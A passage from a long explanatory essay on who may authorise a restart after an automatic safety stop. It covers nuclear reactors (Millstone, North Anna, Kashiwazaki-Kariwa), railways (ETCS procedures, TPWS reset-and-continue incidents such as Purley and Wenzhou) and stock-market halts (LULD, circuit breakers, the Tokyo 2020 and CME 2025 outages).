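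The owner's assurances that it had fixed broken parts had proved unreliable, so a list of required repairs would not have been enough as a restart condition. In 1996 the NRC therefore ordered the owner to have independent contractors verify the corrective work. It also required outside oversight of how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns. The commissioners allowed Unit 3 to restart in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The owner retired Unit 1.

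The GAO was much more critical of what the NRC had done before the shutdown. It found that at Millstone, Salem and the Cooper plant in Nebraska, the NRC forced the owners to correct their problems only after the owners had shut the plants down themselves. When Salem was down again in the mid-1990s, the NRC listed 43 deficiencies that the owner had to address before restart, all but five of which had been present while the plant was running.

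The NRC was evidently much stricter about starting these reactors than about letting them run. One practical reason is that the regulator has to justify stopping a running reactor, and the GAO reported that inspectors found it hard to tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. Once the reactor is down, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to keep it down. A restart is therefore a good opportunity to get old problems fixed, but the stricter treatment could also discourage an owner from shutting down voluntarily. The GAO's findings do not show whether any owner kept a reactor running for that reason.

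### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the consent of the neighbours

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, is the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran the Fukushima plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. In July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa harder than its design had allowed for. Three reactors that were producing power and a fourth that was starting up shut down automatically. The other three were already shut down.

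All seven reactors then stayed shut down for well over a year. The national authorities had to be satisfied that the plant was safe, but TEPCO also sought the agreement of Niigata prefecture and the local municipalities. Power companies in Japan seek this consent because of their safety agreements with local governments and the custom of not restarting a reactor against a governor's wishes. The country's reactor law does not require it. Unit 7 restarted in May 2009, after the governor agreed, and is the only one of the four tripped reactors to have run since.

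The Fukushima disaster led to a nationwide reactor shutdown and made consent much harder to get. Japan's new nuclear regulator concluded in December 2017 that Units 6 and 7 met its stricter standards. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, and lifted the ban at the end of 2023. The governor of Niigata consented in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December.

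TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026. The next day, an alarm sounded in the control rod equipment as the rods were being withdrawn, so TEPCO reinserted them and stopped the reactor. It concluded that the alarm had reacted to small changes in electric current within the safe range, changed the alarm's setting, and restarted the reactor on 9 February. As at the LHC, the remedy for a needless alarm was to make the equipment less sensitive, which is reasonable but would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong.

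By June the reactor was back in operation, and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, counted 15 restarts among the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster. Unit 7 will restart more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule in building its counter-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). The delay is unrelated to why the reactor stopped. After a long enough shutdown, restarting becomes something like applying for a new licence, and the plant has to meet requirements that did not exist when it last ran.

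### Is outside approval worth the delay?

The main argument for outside approval is that the regulator does not lose money while the reactor is down. In September 2011, a petitioner, Thomas Saporito, complained that Dominion's schedule for North Anna put economics ahead of safety. The NRC answered that the schedule depended on completing the work needed to demonstrate that the plant was safe. That answer is little evidence of Dominion's motives, but they mattered less than they would have after an ordinary trip because Dominion had to satisfy Leeds before restarting.

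The NRC's independence did not make it vigilant at Millstone, where it knew about the problems for years and relied on the owner's promises. That independence may also be less secure now. In 2026 the NRC has been extensively revising its regulations under a presidential order. According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the changes affect 47 regulations. The letter also raises questions about their effect on "independent oversight, and public confidence".

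Public confidence is a separate reason to involve an outside regulator. At the North Anna briefing, Commissioner George Apostolakis worried that people were frightened when they read in the papers that an earthquake had exceeded the design basis, even when the experts thought the plant was safe. About 200 people came to an NRC meeting near the plant on a weekday afternoon. The NRC could show them its own inspections, but it could not persuade everyone, as Beyond Nuclear's reaction shows, and it formally decided Saporito's petition only five months after approving the restart.

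Local consent in Niigata responds to the same problem more directly, because the people who would have to flee an accident have some say through their governor. Its weakness is that it has no restart criteria. Dominion knew it had to show that there was no functional damage, and roughly how to show it, but TEPCO had no comparable test that would oblige a governor to agree once the company passed it.

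Requiring the regulator's approval can delay a restart. Dominion Energy said at the time that it expected to finish the tests and repairs on Unit 1 by late September, and approval came about six weeks after that. The NRC was responsible for only part of this delay. Dominion told the commissioners on 21 October that the units were ready, the day after it had answered the last of the staff's urgent questions, though its own committee had still not finished reviewing Unit 2. By that account, the plant waited three weeks for the NRC after its owner thought it was ready, plus any time the NRC's questions had added earlier. The whole programme of inspections, tests and analysis cost Dominion more than $21 million. The delay and expense seem modest for the first American reactors to go through an earthquake stronger than their design basis, but they would be excessive if every failed feedwater pump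 led to the same process.

A regulator that has seen many plants may know what to look for before a restart, even if the owner knows its own plant better. The NRC had little experience of such a shutdown, as POWER Magazine pointed out, and it depended on Dominion for most of the data. But Dominion had no experience of one either, and the NRC used what engineers had learned at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after 2007 to ask about buried pipes, fuel and other things that the older guidance did not fully cover.

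Shared authority can also blur responsibility, since an owner whose restart goes wrong can blame the regulator for approving it. The North Anna arrangement limited this risk by having Dominion make the case for restart, run the tests and operate the reactors, while the NRC decided whether the case was good enough. That separation had weakened earlier at Millstone. An independent auditor quoted by the GAO wrote that the NRC had lost the public's confidence by failing to act more aggressively, and that this would make it harder for the owner to regain any.

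## Who may move a train, or reopen a line, after an automatic stop?

After an automatic stop, the driver may restart the train, but only with permission from the signaller, who sets the routes and can see where the other trains are. Railways don't require the root cause to be found first, because a stopped train blocks a line that other trains need and its driver can often release the brakes within a minute. A reactor's owner, by contrast, has hours or days to find out why it tripped. In Britain, some drivers have restarted without asking the signaller, and nothing in the cab prevented them.

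### The European procedure

The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives each train permission to run as far as a certain point and supervises it from on board. Running past that point, or any of several other events, trips the train, which means the system stops it automatically. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of a handbook for drivers, lists twelve messages that can explain a trip on the driver's screen. A trip caused by an emergency stop order points to a real hazard, but others may be false, for instance when the train has lost radio contact or failed to read a balise, a transponder between the rails.

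The driver's response starts the same way in every case. The driver's steps are in another chapter, the European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, and the signaller's are in the European Union Agency for Railways' *ERTMS Operational Principles and Rules* (2019). On lines with level 1 or 2 of the system, they run as follows:

1. In trip mode, the emergency brake stops the train. The driver must assume that there is a dangerous situation, but has no responsibility for the train's movement.
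2. Once the train is standing still, a symbol flashes on the screen and the driver acknowledges it.
3. The train changes to post-trip mode, which releases the emergency brake. This is the reset.
4. The driver tells the signaller what has happened.
5. The signaller checks that the route meets all the conditions for a train to use it, and looks for temporary speed limits and other restrictions.
6. The signaller issues "European Instruction 2", which includes those restrictions. Without it, the driver may not continue forward.
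7. The driver selects "Start" and follows the instruction.

The driver may then have to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. A signaller who can establish that the track is free may waive this requirement if national rules allow. National rules also govern how the signaller checks the route, so the same kind of automatic stop can lead to different checks on either side of a border. The European Commission (2023) has since amended the operating rules to reduce the differences between countries.

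The driver therefore restarts the train, but the signaller authorises the move, and each has information the other lacks. The driver can see the message on the screen and the track as far as the next bend. The signaller cannot see the driver's screen, but can see which sections of track are occupied, how the points are set and where the other trains are going. A driver who has just run past the permitted point cannot tell from the cab whether another train is about to cross, but the signaller usually can.

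The signaller needs to know only that the way ahead is safe. Nobody has to find the root cause first, although the NRC's guidelines would require that at a reactor. As with the dust at the LHC, this is reasonable as long as the protection still works. If the on-board equipment has failed, the driver must report that too, and separate national rules apply.

The rules require the signaller's permission, but the equipment mostly does not enforce it. The "Start" button works if the train is standing still in post-trip mode with valid data, a communication session and no emergency stop order outstanding. The driver does not need to have received Instruction 2 for the button to work. At level 2, a control centre linked to the train by radio then sends a new permission to run or proposes a restricted way of driving. At level 1, the train offers to change to "staff responsible" mode, in which the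 driver takes charge of the movement. A level 1 driver could apparently get this far without calling the signaller.

The only exception to asking first is when an emergency makes it necessary to back away at once. The driver may then decide to reverse and tell the signaller afterwards. Each country sets a maximum distance, and the brakes come on again if the train exceeds it. The exception makes sense because the track behind was clear moments earlier, while the track ahead is in doubt. It is limited because another train may be following.

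### Purley, 18 August 2006

Most British lines have a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The industry had fitted it to around 13,000 signals by 2003, about 42% of the total, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). Under the rule book, drivers had to call the signaller immediately after TPWS stopped them, but the brakes released after about a minute whether they called or not.

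The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) describes a case in which a driver did not call. A freight train bound for Acton with 18 empty wagons backed out of a yard into platform 4. The driver stopped with the front of his locomotive 12.9 metres from signal T172, which hung five metres above the track. He was too close to see it and would have had to stop about 25 metres away to tell whether it was green. The freight company had once told drivers to stop a locomotive's length short of the signal, but had dropped this from its working instructions the year before.

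The freight train's driver could see the platform 5 signal at his eye level. It turned green for a passenger train to Charing Cross, and he mistook it for his own. Both trains pulled away at almost the same time, towards the same stretch of track. At 11:03:09 the freight train passed T172 at red. TPWS stopped it 35 metres beyond the signal. The passenger train's driver had seen the danger, braked from about 12 mph and stopped while still in the platform.

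TPWS had stopped the freight train as intended, but the train set off again at 11:04:01, between 30 and 45 seconds after stopping. The driver had reset TPWS by removing and reinserting the key that controlled the locomotive, which shut down the cab and restarted it. This took about 30 seconds, and other freight drivers did it too. The approved method was to press a button to acknowledge the braking and then speak to the signaller, while the brakes stayed on until 59 seconds after they had first applied. By restarting the cab instead, the driver skipped the call and waited about half a minute less.

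The freight train then forced its way through points that the signaller had set for the passenger train, and damaged them. The driver did not notice. The signaller saw on his panel that the train was still moving and radioed two passenger trains to stop, but the freight locomotive did not have the same radio. He could have reached its driver only through another control office, which would have taken time, so he turned the next signal on its route to red. The driver stopped there, 1,650 yards past T172, and picked up the telephone at the signal. He learned only then that he had passed a red signal.

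He had been driving trains for 36 years and had never done so before. He could not explain afterwards why he had driven on, but RAIB thought he had probably mistaken the stop for a false trip. TPWS had already braked his train twice at Purley for reasons the investigators could not establish. He expected it to happen again that morning, so he had pressed an override button as he left the yard. The override switched itself off after about a minute, shortly before he reached the signal, and TPWS would not have stopped him if it had lasted a little longer.

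Other factors contributed to the mistake. He could see green signals ahead on the line he expected to take, but they too were for the passenger train. He had slept badly because of a thunderstorm. His company's 1999 training video did not cover calling the signaller after a TPWS stop, and the manager who assessed drivers at his depot had never received any TPWS training.

His conclusion was not absurd given what he could see and remember, but it was wrong, and the signaller could have told him so in a few seconds. The strongest reason for dividing the authority on a railway is that an honest and experienced driver can be certain that a trip was false and have no way to check from the cab.

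### How often drivers reset and continue

The British term for what happened at Purley is "reset and continue". RAIB counted 22 cases between July 2001 and its report in August 2007. By the end of 2014 there had been 41, after 929 occasions when a train passed a signal at danger and TPWS stopped it, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group. That is

41 / 929 ≈ 4.4%,

or about one stop in 23. The equipment itself failed much less often. Between January 2002 and April 2013, TPWS should have braked a train that had passed a signal at danger on 1,770 occasions, and it did not operate as it should on five of them. In two of the five, staff had already found a fault and switched the equipment off. Drivers overruling a correct stop were therefore a bigger weakness than equipment that failed to make one.

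The 4.4% covers only trains that had passed signals. TPWS also brakes trains that approach a speed restriction or the end of a terminal platform too fast, and drivers often considered those stops unnecessary. RSSB, the industry's safety body, estimated that there were about three times as many brake applications as drivers correctly reported, and that the unreported ones were of these two kinds. Reporting meant calling the signaller and then writing an account. Many drivers had evidently grown used to resetting TPWS without telling anyone, usually with no harm done. (How habit and haste affect such decisions more generally is a later subject.)

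To reduce needless stops, the industry relaxed the reporting rules in 2005, adjusted the speed setting at terminal platforms, and applied to remove about 40% of the equipment at speed restrictions. Removing protection because drivers ignore it can be reasonable, since drivers are more likely to believe a stop is justified when needless stops are rare. At Purley, two unexplained stops seem to have been enough to mislead someone.

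The latest readily available count of drivers overriding TPWS ends in 2014. The rail regulator, ORR, said in its 2024–25 report that the number of signals passed at danger was still increasing, while high-risk cases were relatively stable. The increase gives TPWS more chances to stop a train and drivers more chances to override it, but it doesn't show how often they do so now.

### Three lights for new trains

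Drivers also drove on because the cab display did not show clearly why the train had braked. On the original panel, the same red light flashed whether TPWS or the older Automatic Warning System (AWS) had braked the train. AWS sounds a horn before a signal at caution or danger and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. On many older trains the panel was outside the driver's main field of view. In May 2006 a freight driver at Newport misread a signal, did not see the light flashing and drove on, apparently without suspecting that TPWS had stopped his train.

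RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*, a project that ran from 2007 to 2009, developed panels to help drivers work out which system had braked the train. The industry had also wanted drivers to be able to tell whether they had been stopped for passing a red signal or for going too fast. It adopted a design with three indicator lights, and the industry standard requires this design on new trains that use lines with TPWS.

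Fitting the new panel to a train under construction adds very little cost. For existing trains, a working group led by the train companies' association concluded that the change was not "reasonably practicable", a British safety test that weighs a measure's cost against the risk it would remove. Each company then made its own decision. The 2015 strategy asked the companies to reassess the change with updated costs, and to consider the new lights whenever an older train received European equipment.

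The strategy also estimated the remaining risk from all the collisions and derailments that TPWS could influence at 0.66 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death. At £1.8 million for each death prevented, plus damage to trains and track, removing all of that risk would have been worth about £2.4 million a year. New panels would have removed only part of it. However, the estimate assumed that the industry had already solved the reset-and-continue problem, apart from a small allowance, so it is a poor guide to what a refit would have been worth.

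It is also doubtful that a better panel would have changed the outcome at Purley. The driver knew TPWS had stopped him but blamed an unexplained fault. A light that specifically meant a red signal might have made him look again, or he might have blamed the same fault for that too. RAIB recommended a clearer indication, but it also recommended preventing drivers from using the key to reset TPWS. That would have kept his train stopped for longer, but it would not have made him call the signaller.

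### Nine seconds at Chalfont & Latimer

On the evening of 21 June 2020, a Chiltern Railways train passed a red signal at almost 60 mph on a London Underground line north-west of London. A raised arm beside the track struck a lever on the train called a tripcock, which triggered the emergency brake, and the train stopped 312 metres past the signal. According to RAIB's *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss, Chalfont & Latimer station* (2021), the driver reset the tripcock about five seconds later, and the train was moving again four seconds after that.

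The driver did not remember the red signal and thought the stop was spurious. The train reached 27 mph, ran through one set of points that lay against it, and crossed over towards a platform where another passenger train was standing. The driver felt a kick as the train changed tracks, put on the emergency brake, and stopped 23 metres short. The other train had been leaving the platform when the signalling detected the overrun and turned its signal red, and its driver had stopped almost at once.

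RAIB found that the driver was probably fatigued, and he was later diagnosed with sleep apnoea. He also did not know the procedure properly, and his company's assessments had failed to pick this up. In 2015 he had reset another protection system at Marylebone and driven on without authority. In his career, the signaller had dealt with ten to twelve trains that passed red signals, but none of their drivers had reset the tripcock and carried on without permission.

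TPWS would at least have held the brakes on for a minute. London Underground's own trains on the line had another safeguard, which limited them to 10 mph for three minutes after a tripcock reset. At that speed, about 4.5 metres a second, a train covers

4.5 × 180 ≈ 800 metres

before the limit ends. The Chiltern train had stopped about 530 metres from the junction, so it would still have been crawling when it got there. The driver's type of train did not have this device. Another Chiltern type did, but its limit lasted only ten seconds, or about 45 metres, which RAIB considered to have minimal practical effect.

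A speed limit of this kind does not depend on the driver correctly diagnosing why the train stopped. Some drivers will restart when they should not, and the lower speed gives them more time to see what is ahead. RAIB recommended that Chiltern review the risks of resetting protection equipment on the Underground's lines, with the Underground's help. Stewart (2025), in *RAIB Report*, told the investigators that the regulator had closed that recommendation and planned no further action unless it learned that it had received inaccurate information.

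### Wootton Bassett, 7 March 2015

A crew can also prevent the automatic stop, so that the question of who may restart the train never arises. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) is about a West Coast Railways train travelling from Bristol towards Southend. *Tangmere*, a steam locomotive built in 1947, was pulling the train's 13 coaches and had both AWS and TPWS.

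As the train neared the junction at 59 mph, AWS sounded a horn to warn of a temporary speed restriction. The driver had up to 2.7 seconds to acknowledge it and took 4.1, so the brakes came on. He was leaning out of the side window because steam and smoke blocked his view ahead, and he probably had trouble hearing the horn. The rules required him to let the train stop and call the signaller. Instead, he indicated to the fireman that AWS had applied the brakes, expecting him to open a valve that would release them. The fireman did so after the brakes had been on for about 12 seconds.

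Neither man fully understood that the same valve also prevented TPWS from applying the brakes. While they were dealing with the brakes, the driver missed a yellow signal, which meant the next one was red. TPWS then detected the train approaching the red signal at 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit at that point, and signalled for the brakes to apply, but they did not. The driver eventually saw the signal and braked, but the train ran 550 metres past it and stopped across the junction. An express from Swansea had gone through 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal.

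RAIB calculated that if TPWS had been working, it would have stopped the train about 420 metres past the signal, clear of the line the express had used. The crew had bypassed the brakes to avoid a delay, because a heavy steam train is slow to get going again. The locomotive's data recorder held usable records from only three earlier days of main-line running, and crews had bypassed AWS on two of them. Another crew had apparently done it twice in the depot at Bristol that same day. RAIB concluded that the practice had almost certainly become accepted among some of the crew. In October 2015, near Doncaster, a West Coast Railways fireman on a different locomotive bypassed a TPWS brake application to save time.

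A seal on the valve should have shown whether someone had opened it. Several witnesses had never seen one, and the driver who took the train out that morning did not normally check. The recorder channel that monitored the valve had been out of order for at least ten months, and West Coast Railways did not routinely look at the recordings.

This time the driver called the signaller after the train stopped, but he reported that the signal before the red one had been green. Later checks showed that it had been yellow. The signaller had no alarm for trains passing a red signal, and the points were undamaged because he had already set them for this train. He therefore filled in the form for a signalling fault and allowed the driver to go on to Swindon. During the call, the fireman had closed the valve on his own initiative.

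The signaller had the authority to refuse, but he based his decision on the account of the driver, who wanted to move. Unlike the NRC at North Anna, a signaller cannot send inspectors first. He decides using a panel and a radio while trains wait. Automatic alarms and data sent directly from the train would reduce his dependence on the driver's report.

### When a stopped train cannot get away: Wenzhou, 2011

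Trains could be built so that they cannot move after an automatic stop until the signaller releases them electronically. That would have stopped the drivers at Purley and Chalfont & Latimer, but it would also hold a train in place whenever the link failed. In July 2006, a month before Purley, a driver at Reading realised that he had passed a red signal and drove on anyway because he believed he should get his train to a safer place. He broke the rules, but his worry about leaving the train where it was was not foolish.

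On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou in eastern China. The damage disturbed the track circuits, which caused the automatic protection on high-speed train D3115 to stop it. According to the Chinese government's investigation report of December 2011, the dispatcher had already told the driver to continue slowly, on sight, if he met a red signal, so he had permission to move. But the faulty track circuit kept the train from switching to low-speed mode, and several attempts to restart failed. The driver also called the dispatcher repeatedly but could not get through.

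D3115 stood there for about eight minutes. Meanwhile, a flaw in the control equipment at the next station made the occupied section appear clear, and a second train, D301, set off towards it. D3115 had just begun to move slowly forward when D301 hit it from behind, killing forty people.

An easier restart might have saved those lives, but only if the first train had happened to get far enough ahead of the second, whose driver nobody had warned. The more serious failure was that the signalling no longer protected the train while it stood still. Waiting for permission is the cautious choice only if something reliable keeps other trains away. If the fault that stopped a train may also have hidden it from the signaller, the traffic behind it has to be halted before anyone discusses a restart.

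### Reopening a line after an earthquake

An earthquake can stop every train on a line at once. The signaller's panel is then of limited use, because it may show a clear route over a bridge that has shifted. On Japan's high-speed railways, seismometers beside the line and near the coast trigger a cut in the power supply, which makes the trains brake. The railway then uses readings of how strongly the ground shook to decide how much inspection each stretch of line needs before normal running resumes.

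Broadly, trains can restart at low speed after weaker shaking above the stopping threshold, while staff on board watch the track. If they find nothing wrong, speeds can go back up. After stronger shaking, staff must first inspect the line on foot, including the track and its supporting structures. The company's control centre lifts the restrictions section by section, so a lightly shaken section need not wait for a badly shaken one.

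This resembles the graded inspections at North Anna, except that the railway can use instrument readings to sort the cases within minutes. A seismometer measures shaking only where it stands, and soft ground a short distance away may have moved more. Running the first train slowly guards against this, much as the probe bunch did at the LHC. But the train may have people on board, so there is good reason to send people to inspect the track on foot when the readings are high.

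## Who reopens a market, or lets a trading firm back in, after a halt?

When the price of a US share moves too far too fast, the exchange that lists it halts trading and tries to reopen it by auction five minutes later. Nobody has to find out first why the price moved. After a computer failure, the exchange's managers decide when to reopen, and their decision depends largely on whether brokers are ready to return. Risk limits can also cut off a single trading firm while the market stays open. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) keeps the firm out until the firm consents to return, and the company that settles its trades may also have to consent.

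### How a halted share reopens

US exchanges agreed on a common scheme for halting trading in individual shares after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices swung violently in a short time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, made the scheme permanent in 2019. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the full rules.

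A data processor calculates a band of permitted prices for each share. If R is the average price over the previous five minutes and p is a set percentage, the band runs

from R − pR to R + pR

For most of the day, large-company shares priced above $3 can trade up to 5% above or below their average price, according to LULD Plan, the scheme's website. A share that has averaged $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

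Suppose sellers push the lowest asking price down to $23.75. Unless buyers take or sellers withdraw every offer at that price within 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange, where the company has its main listing, must declare a pause. Nobody may trade the share on any exchange during the pause, but traders can still post prices at which they would buy or sell.

Five minutes later, the listing exchange tries to reopen the share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Under a procedure Nasdaq proposed in a notice reprinted by Justia (2017), the share starts trading again unless there is an imbalance between buy and sell orders, in which case Nasdaq extends the pause. In a related Nasdaq procedure, described in an SEC notice, each extension adds five minutes and widens the range of acceptable reopening prices, until the auction produces a price inside the range.

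A *timed halt* ends after a fixed period unless it is extended. For a US share, it lasts at least five minutes, and software applies the rule for extending it. The halt ends when the listing exchange reports a reopening price. If the share is still halted in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

The scheme covers 17 exchanges, but only the listing exchange can end a pause in the normal way. This rule brings the orders together in one auction, so the exchanges do not each reopen the share at a different price. It also makes a normal reopening depend on the listing exchange's computers, which may fail during the pause.

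If that happens, the exchange must report that it cannot reopen the share. The processor then publishes a new band, and the other exchanges may resume trading, though not until at least ten minutes after the pause began. For the first 30 seconds the band is three times its usual width. Its centre is the price at which the share got stuck, so the share in the example could trade between

23.75 × 0.85 ≈ $20.19 and 23.75 × 1.15 ≈ $27.31

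If the exchange with authority to restart trading cannot use it, that authority passes to the other exchanges. Passing authority from signaller to driver would be dangerous on a railway, because the driver cannot see what the signaller sees. The other exchanges are in a better position than the driver because they all receive the same price band and must enforce it.

### What the pause is for

A share can plunge because of a typing error, a faulty trading program or bad news about the company. If bad news is the cause, the price should fall and there is nothing to repair. The plan's stated purpose for the pauses is "to accommodate more fundamental price moves", which the price bands alone would obstruct.

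The pause gives people time to learn what happened and enter orders. Buyers who were not watching when the price fell may decide that the share is now cheap. Trading can restart when the orders produce an acceptable price, which the auction tests directly, whereas at a reactor an expert has to infer from records whether the plant is fit to run.

Reopening without an explanation is also less risky here than at Salem, because the protection is still working. No exchange may resume trading in the share without a new price band. If the price moves too far again, the likely result is another pause, although some people will have traded at bad prices by then. But an auction cannot separate a faulty program's orders from genuine ones, so the program has to be stopped by the firm that runs it or by a limit on that firm's trading.

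The same reasoning applies when the whole market stops. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* gives three thresholds, measured as falls in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close. If the index had closed at 6,000, they would work as follows:

| Fall | Index level | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Rest of the day |

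According to an SEC notice, the two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can begin after 3:25 p.m. Nasdaq says that the data processors declare a market-wide halt during regular hours and that the listing exchanges apply it to their own shares. NYSE's exchanges then reopen with auctions.

These halts are for falls that "may exhaust market liquidity" (Federal Register, 2020), meaning that sellers may run out of buyers. It is disputed whether the halts calm a fall or make traders hurry to sell before a halt begins. The exchanges must investigate, but they have up to six months after the halt to send the SEC their analysis and recommendations. Unlike the review at a reactor, which comes before the restart, this one comes long after trading resumes, and its purpose is to improve the rules.

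### Why a share halted at night stays shut until morning

A halt of fifteen minutes, or even five, may be long enough in the middle of a trading day, when thousands of people can respond, but at night there may be hardly anyone available. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), major US exchanges were to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas. The exchanges wrote a different rule for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time.

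Overnight, trading in a share does not pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of its band. The band is fixed and runs from 20% below the lower of two earlier prices to 20% above the higher. Staff at the listing exchange may halt trading if, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the band. Trading then cannot resume before the session ends at 4 a.m., so a halt at 9:30 p.m. would last at least six and a half hours.

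The SEC approved this rule in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), reasoning that the next session would probably have more liquidity. This fits the purpose of a pause, because an auction at midnight might attract too few orders to give a sensible price. However, owners of a halted share cannot sell for the rest of the night, even if the reason for the halt disappears within minutes. The exchanges describe the rule as a first phase and plan to replace it after studying how overnight trading works.

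### Tokyo, 1 October 2020

After a computer failure, a reopening auction is of no use until the exchange can handle orders reliably. At 7:04 a.m. on 1 October 2020, a memory card failed in one of two storage devices behind the Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system. The second device should have taken over within 30 seconds but did not, because the engineers had relied on a manual for an older model and left a setting in the wrong position. Four outside directors of the exchange's parent company reconstructed the day in Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020).

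The exchange began accepting orders at 8:00 as usual, while its staff were still trying to restore the system. At 8:36 it told brokers that trading would not start. But the normal commands for halting trading depended on the failed storage, and so did the emergency command meant to back them up, so at 8:54 the staff cut the network connection to the brokers.

The computers that match orders kept running behind the broken connection. At 9:00 they began to execute the orders that had already come in, and the exchange published the resulting trades for about a minute. At 9:11 it announced that the trades were invalid.

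Engineers forced the switch to the second storage device at 9:26, and the staff's screens worked again. This dealt with the original fault less than half an hour after the normal opening time, but the exchange stayed shut all day.

Its managers considered two ways to reopen. If they reconnected the brokers, the system would send out notices of the trades that the exchange had just declared invalid, and the brokers' own computers might act on them. If they rebooted the system instead, it would erase those trades, along with all the orders. But the brokers would receive no notice that their orders had expired, so their systems would still show the orders at the exchange. Resending the orders would require special handling that many brokers could not manage.

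Before 11:00, the staff asked brokers and software suppliers whether they could cope with a reboot. The brokers that said they could accounted for no more than about 38% of trading value, and all of them were overseas firms. The online brokers, which served most small investors, said they could not. A supplier to many medium-sized brokers did not know, because it had never tested a reboot. The exchange had not tried one either, even on a test system. Miyahara Koichiro, the exchange's president, decided to call off trading for the whole day, and the exchange announced this at 11:45. It replaced the faulty hardware that evening and opened normally the next morning.

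The outside directors thought the decision was reasonable in the circumstances, but they criticised the exchange for not having worked out criteria or procedures for resuming after an abnormal halt. With procedures that brokers knew and had tested, it might have reopened the same day. The directors relied on the exchange for most of their facts, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange itself admits, in slides from its *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures* (2020), that it had no rule for resuming trading after a system failure.

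When the exchange refused orders during a halt in 2012, brokers asked it to accept them in future halts, because a backlog of unsent orders slows the restart. After that, it did so whenever it could. This policy works well if the exchange can halt trading properly, but in 2020 it left the exchange with orders that it could neither execute fairly nor return. The directors thought the outage would probably have been less serious if the exchange had accepted no orders that morning.

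### The restart criteria Tokyo wrote afterwards

The exchange then consulted brokers, investors and software suppliers, with Japan's financial regulator observing. The result was the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Proposed Revision to "Contingency Plan with Regard to Trading"* (2021), which it planned to bring into force that April. The plan sets out what the exchange should consider before resuming:

- **Brokers unable to trade.** The general guide is whether they normally account for more than 50% of trading value.
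- **Small investors.** The exchange checks whether retail investors account for more than about 30% of trading value, and whether about five or more brokers that handle their orders are involved. The wording suggests that this means brokers that cannot trade.
- **Time.** There must be at least 15 minutes for entering orders and at least 15 minutes for trading.

The last condition means the exchange must be ready for orders at least half an hour before the close. The numbers are guides, and the exchange can depart from them if they do not suit the situation. Its staff ask the person responsible for trading at each broker whether the broker is ready.

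These criteria concern the users of the system more than the system itself. An exchange can be in working order and still be unfit to reopen, because its prices are supposed to reflect what many people think a share is worth. Reopening for a few overseas firms in October 2020 would have let them set prices while most Japanese investors could not trade. But waiting until every broker was ready would let the least prepared one keep the whole market shut. The 50% guide is a rough compromise between the two.

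It would not have changed the outcome in 2020. If u is the share of trading value that belongs to brokers unable to trade, then on that morning

u ≥ 1 − 0.38 = 0.62,

which is well above one half. The old contingency plan already contained the 50% figure as a guide for halting trading, and Miyahara's decision took it into account. The useful part of the reform was the work that could bring u down next time. The exchange and its brokers agreed that a reboot was an acceptable way to resume, settled what would happen to the orders, and planned regular drills.

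The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Trading resumption through a system reboot* explains that, under the new arrangement, a reboot cancels every order the exchange is still holding. Brokers must normally resend their customers' orders, unless they have agreed otherwise with the customer. Trades that the system completed properly before the halt remain valid if the broker has received notice of them.

Suppose a customer ordered 1,000 shares and the exchange had filled 400 when the system failed. The customer keeps the 400, and the reboot cancels the order for the other 600. The broker can send a new order for 600 and link it to the old one in its records, or ask the customer to place the order again.

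A reboot also resets each share's base price, the central price from which trading starts, to that morning's figure. A share that began the day at ¥100 and had fallen to ¥88 would restart from ¥100. The reset discards information about what people were willing to pay, and brokers have to know about it in advance. The 15 minutes for entering orders give investors some time to take the earlier fall into account.

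### Chicago, November 2025: whether to wait or move

At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day, CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, told clients that it had halted its markets because of technical issues. The cooling had failed at its main data centre, which was near Chicago and belonged to another company, CyrusOne. CME's recovery plan called for a move to a backup site in the New York area, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). But CME expected the interruption to be brief and chose not to switch, Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported.

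CME's futures and options markets reopened at 8:30 the next morning, nearly eleven hours after the announcement. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) reports that the halt stopped trading in stock, bond, currency and commodity products. As in a Tokyo reboot, CME cancelled orders that were good only for that day, but it kept those that customers had marked good until cancelled if it had acknowledged them. MNI's *CME to Reopen at 8:30 Eastern Time* reported these terms before trading resumed, so brokers could prepare.

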